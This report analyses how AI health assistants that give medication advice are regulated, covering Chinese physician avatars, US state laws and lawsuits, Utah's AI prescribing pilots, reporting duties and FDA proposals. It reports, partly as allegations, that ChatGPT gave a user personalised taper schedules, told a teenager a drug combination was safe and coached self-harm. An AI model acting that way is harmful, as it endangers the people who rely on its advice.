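| "Take 22 units", under a doctor's written plan | Device; the FDA has cleared one | Device, class IIb or III | Device, probably class III |

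The first row contains the loophole, because a general chatbot can answer at length without officially having a medical purpose, and nothing stops its answers from moving into the second row during a conversation. ChatGPT gave Bowen Wan taper schedules specific to her and her medicine, even though it was offered to her as a general product.

### When software looks like a doctor

*Ant Afu Has Become China's Top AI Health Management App* (Qian, 2025) reports that Afu's "avatars", chatbot versions of real physicians, cannot prescribe but had answered over 27 million consultations by December 2025. The avatar of Duan Tao, who directs obstetrics and gynaecology at Shanghai East Hospital, had completed 160,000. Spending two minutes reading each of those conversations would take Duan more than two and a half years of full-time work.

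The avatars have advantages. Duan told Qian that about 70% of patients' questions are basic, often repeated ones about pregnancy. Men account for 24% of the avatar's consultations, which suggests that partners use it too. But a question about pregnancy can also involve an epilepsy drug or a blood-pressure tablet, and some of these drugs can harm a fetus. Someone who hears the answer in a famous obstetrician's voice may see less need to check it.

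China's 2022 rules forbid AI software from impersonating doctors or replacing them in providing online care. Whether the avatars break this rule depends on whether their conversations count as medical care, which Ant denies, and whether a clearly labelled copy made with the doctor's consent is an impersonation. The rules appear to have been written for a hospital that secretly lets software answer in a doctor's place, and Ant doesn't hide that the avatars are AI.

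Wang argues that governance should consider what a system "invites users to believe it is doing", as well as what the company claims. A doctor in a consultation takes responsibility for the advice and tells the patient when to come back. The avatar copies the doctor's face and manner, but the user may not know whether Duan, the hospital or Ant would answer for a mistake. A regulator could test this objection by asking people just after a conversation who advised them and whether a doctor read their question. If many answered wrongly, the label would not be working.

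Other Chinese rules deal with imitation more generally. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content, including synthetic voices. In December 2025, the internet regulator published draft rules that would require AI with a humanlike personality to remind users that they are talking to software. National health policy also encourages wider use of AI. A November 2025 plan aims to give doctors in almost all primary care clinics AI support by 2030.

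Some US states directly regulate AI that appears to be a licensed clinician. California's AB 489, in effect since January 2026, forbids AI companies from using titles, phrases or features that imply a licensed person is providing the advice. The boards that license health professionals can enforce it. An avatar with a real obstetrician's name, photograph and voice would be very unlikely to comply, even with a label. Illinois and Nevada passed laws on AI in mental health care in 2025, and the Illinois law bars AI from providing therapy.

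These laws protect people from being misled about who is advising them, but they don't cover an assistant that discloses it is AI and then recommends a dangerous dose.

### The Iowa lawsuit

Consumer protection law can apply to an assistant whether or not it is a medical device. On 14 October 2026, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, sued OpenAI in state court under Iowa's consumer fraud law. The lawsuit is about ChatGPT as a whole and does not single out Health in ChatGPT.

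Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia, and coaches people to hurt others or kill themselves (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Kansas accuses OpenAI of failing to provide proper warnings and restrictions, particularly for minors (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). The petition also cites a lawsuit by parents who say ChatGPT told their teenage son that a combination of drugs was safe, which matches the case of Samuel Nelson.

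Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own cases on the same day. Florida had already sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* describes that suit as the first such case by a state. OpenAI replied to the October lawsuits that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

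These are allegations, and the Iowa case may reveal little about medication guidance even if the state wins. Much of it concerns children, and medical advice is one complaint among several. A consumer fraud case depends largely on what OpenAI told people about safety. OpenAI could settle it by changing its warnings and its controls for minors without changing the answers about medicines.

### Utah lets AI prescribe

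In the US, state law decides who may prescribe, and Utah has used that power to let software prescribe in two pilots. A 2024 law allows the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to temporarily relax certain rules for a company testing a product, an arrangement called a regulatory sandbox. The arrangement binds only Utah, so the FDA could still treat the software as a medical device.

The first pilot, with Doctronic, began around the start of 2026. The AI can renew nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions, but only ones that a clinician has already prescribed for that patient. It cannot renew controlled drugs such as strong painkillers. The software confirms that the patient is in Utah, looks up past prescriptions, and asks the questions a doctor would ask before a renewal. It then either sends the prescription to a pharmacy or refers the patient to a physician. Physicians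 review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, Politico reported in January.

A renewal is not necessarily safer than a new prescription, because the patient's health or treatment may have changed since a clinician chose the drug. The 71-year-old man whose kidney function fell to 28 had taken metformin safely for years, and a routine renewal would have been a mistake. The woman with the blood-pressure tablets got the wrong one from an old repeat prescription that nobody had cancelled. Software that checks only whether the patient feels well would miss both problems, so it needs recent test results and proof that the prescriber still wants the patient to take the drug.

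In the second pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health can issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. The company says this is a first in the US. Becker's Hospital Review described the conditions that month in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves each of the first 100 prescriptions before it takes effect, reviews each decision afterwards until the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample.

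Many Americans may welcome AI prescription refills. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) cites an October Pew Research Center survey that found majorities comfortable with them. The article also describes a draft Utah bill from November that would require clinics to tell patients when they use certain AI systems, and would establish when developers, doctors and healthcare organisations are liable for an AI's mistakes. Liability matters because a patient harmed by an AI renewal may find that no doctor made the decision.

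### Would the same stages work for riskier medicines?

Acne creams are a sensible place to start because a poor choice usually means irritated skin or a few wasted weeks, and the patient can generally stop using the cream safely. However, some creams are unsuitable in pregnancy, and a rash may turn out not to be acne.

A physician needs to review far more prescriptions for insulin or warfarin than for acne treatments. If the first 100 include no harmful prescriptions, the true harmful rate could still be as high as about 1 in 33 (the 95% upper limit by the rule of three). If the first 500 include none, the limit falls to about 1 in 167. A rate near 1 in 167 might be tolerable if the harm is a sore face, but not if it is a brain bleed.

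Patients with rare combinations of conditions are another difficulty. Suppose 1 patient in 200 has a combination that makes the usual choice dangerous. There is a 61% chance that none of the first 100 patients has it, so the physician would probably stop approving prescriptions in advance without having seen a single case. With the first 500 patients, that chance falls to 8%.

Reviewing a prescription afterwards also only works if there is time to correct it. A physician who spots an unsuitable cream can phone the patient before much has happened, but the first wrong dose of insulin can kill someone the same night. Other prescriptions may look fine on the day and cause kidney damage after three months. Reviewing the decision alone will never reveal this, so the company would have to check what happened to the patients.

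The weekly sample is the weakest stage. If the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a week, one of which is harmful, and the physician checks 50 of them at random each week, it will take about 20 weeks on average to find a harmful one. The AI may have written 20 harmful prescriptions by then.

Automation bias makes all these figures optimistic, because a physician who has approved 80 good suggestions in a row may look less closely at the next. In at least some cases, the physician should decide on a treatment before seeing the AI's suggestion.

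A version for riskier medicines would count cases separately for each drug and include a minimum number of older patients, people with kidney disease and people taking several medicines. The count would restart whenever the company changed the model. After a harmful prescription, a physician would again have to approve every prescription. Even this may be too weak for insulin, warfarin or a seizure medicine, because most patients would eventually get a prescription that no clinician had examined. UpDoc's approach is better for these drugs. A clinician sets limits for each patient beforehand, and the software works only within them.

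In the rest of the country, federal law allows only licensed practitioners to prescribe prescription drugs. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let AI qualify as a practitioner if both the state and the FDA authorised it. Under the Utah arrangement, the state can approve the prescriber without any federal check of the software, and the bill would close that gap.

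### Who has to be told when something goes wrong

Makers of medical devices have to report serious harm to a regulator. The table gives the deadlines in days, counted from when the company learns of the event.

| | Death | Other serious injury |
|---|---|---|
| US | 30 | 30 |
| EU | 10 | 15 |
| China | 7 | 20 |

Shorter deadlines apply to urgent dangers. In the US, a company has five working days to report if it must act to prevent a risk of substantial harm to the public. In the EU, it has two days to report a serious threat to public health. A company may have to report even if it isn't sure that its product caused the harm. US rules, for example, cover any death or serious injury that the device may have caused or contributed to.

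None of this applies to an assistant outside the device rules. The FDA says it does not intend to check whether low-risk wellness products, even those that are legally devices, comply with its reporting rules. If a general chatbot contributes to an overdose, its maker does not have to tell the FDA. Regulators and the public may learn of the case only from a lawsuit or a newspaper, as they did with Wan and Nelson.

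The reporting deadlines don't start until the company hears about an injury, so a useful duty would also require it to look for harm. The EU comes closest, because device makers there must collect and analyse data on how their products perform after release.

Compensation depends less on whether an assistant counts as a medical device. From 9 December 2026, new EU product liability rules treat software, including AI, as a product. People injured by a defective assistant that came onto the market after that date won't have to prove that the company was careless. If the technology makes a defect too hard to prove, a court can presume one.

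### Lighter or stricter rules?

Supporters of lighter rules point out that people already ask these questions and that many have nobody else to ask. Delay can also harm people, since a safer assistant helps no one while it spends a year in review. Companies also update their models too often for a regulator to examine each version from the beginning. Altman recently told Politico that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Bird quoted this at the press conference as something that attorneys general refuse to accept, but every medicine on the market involves a similar trade-off. Drug companies, however, have to measure both the harms and the benefits before they can sell a medicine.

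An article from the Petrie-Flom Center (2026), a health law centre at Harvard, criticises the FDA for leaving health chatbots unregulated and argues that if OpenAI wants to "play doctor", it should follow the rules. It also says ChatGPT Health lacks any legitimate commitment to its users' safety. That goes too far, because OpenAI tests its models with physicians and publishes results. But there is still a case for stricter rules, because OpenAI chooses the tests, decides what score is good enough, and can keep its incident records private.

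The current line between devices and information also encourages less safe designs. An assistant that recites the label for ibuprofen has a good chance of staying outside the device rules, while one that looks up the user's kidney result and says "don't take it" is far safer but much more likely to count as a device. A company can therefore reduce its legal duties by making its assistant's answers less personal, and missing personal details were the most common fault that Draelos and colleagues found in chatbots' answers. Stricter enforcement of the current rules could push more companies to do this unless regulators also made it practical to get a personalised check approved.

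The FDA has begun to consider a risk-based approach. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes an August paper that considers rating these products on two scales, how independently the software acts and how much harm it could do if it is wrong. Explaining a blood test would rate low on both, and changing an insulin dose would rate high on both. Before release, the company would put the software through a "competency assessment", loosely based on how doctors train, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. Riskier products would be monitored more closely afterwards. The agency took comments until 19 October. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* stresses that the paper is not draft guidance and proposes no change in policy.

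This approach fits medication guidance better than a single decision on a whole chatbot. US law already lets the FDA regulate one function of a product without regulating the others, so OpenAI or Amazon could seek clearance for dose changes without submitting their assistants' advice on sleep. UpDoc's clearance suggests that the FDA and a company could handle updates by agreeing in advance which changes the company may make and which tests each change must pass. The general chatbot would also have to recognise every question about changing a dose and send it to the cleared function. Otherwise someone who asked in an ordinary chat would still get an unchecked answer.
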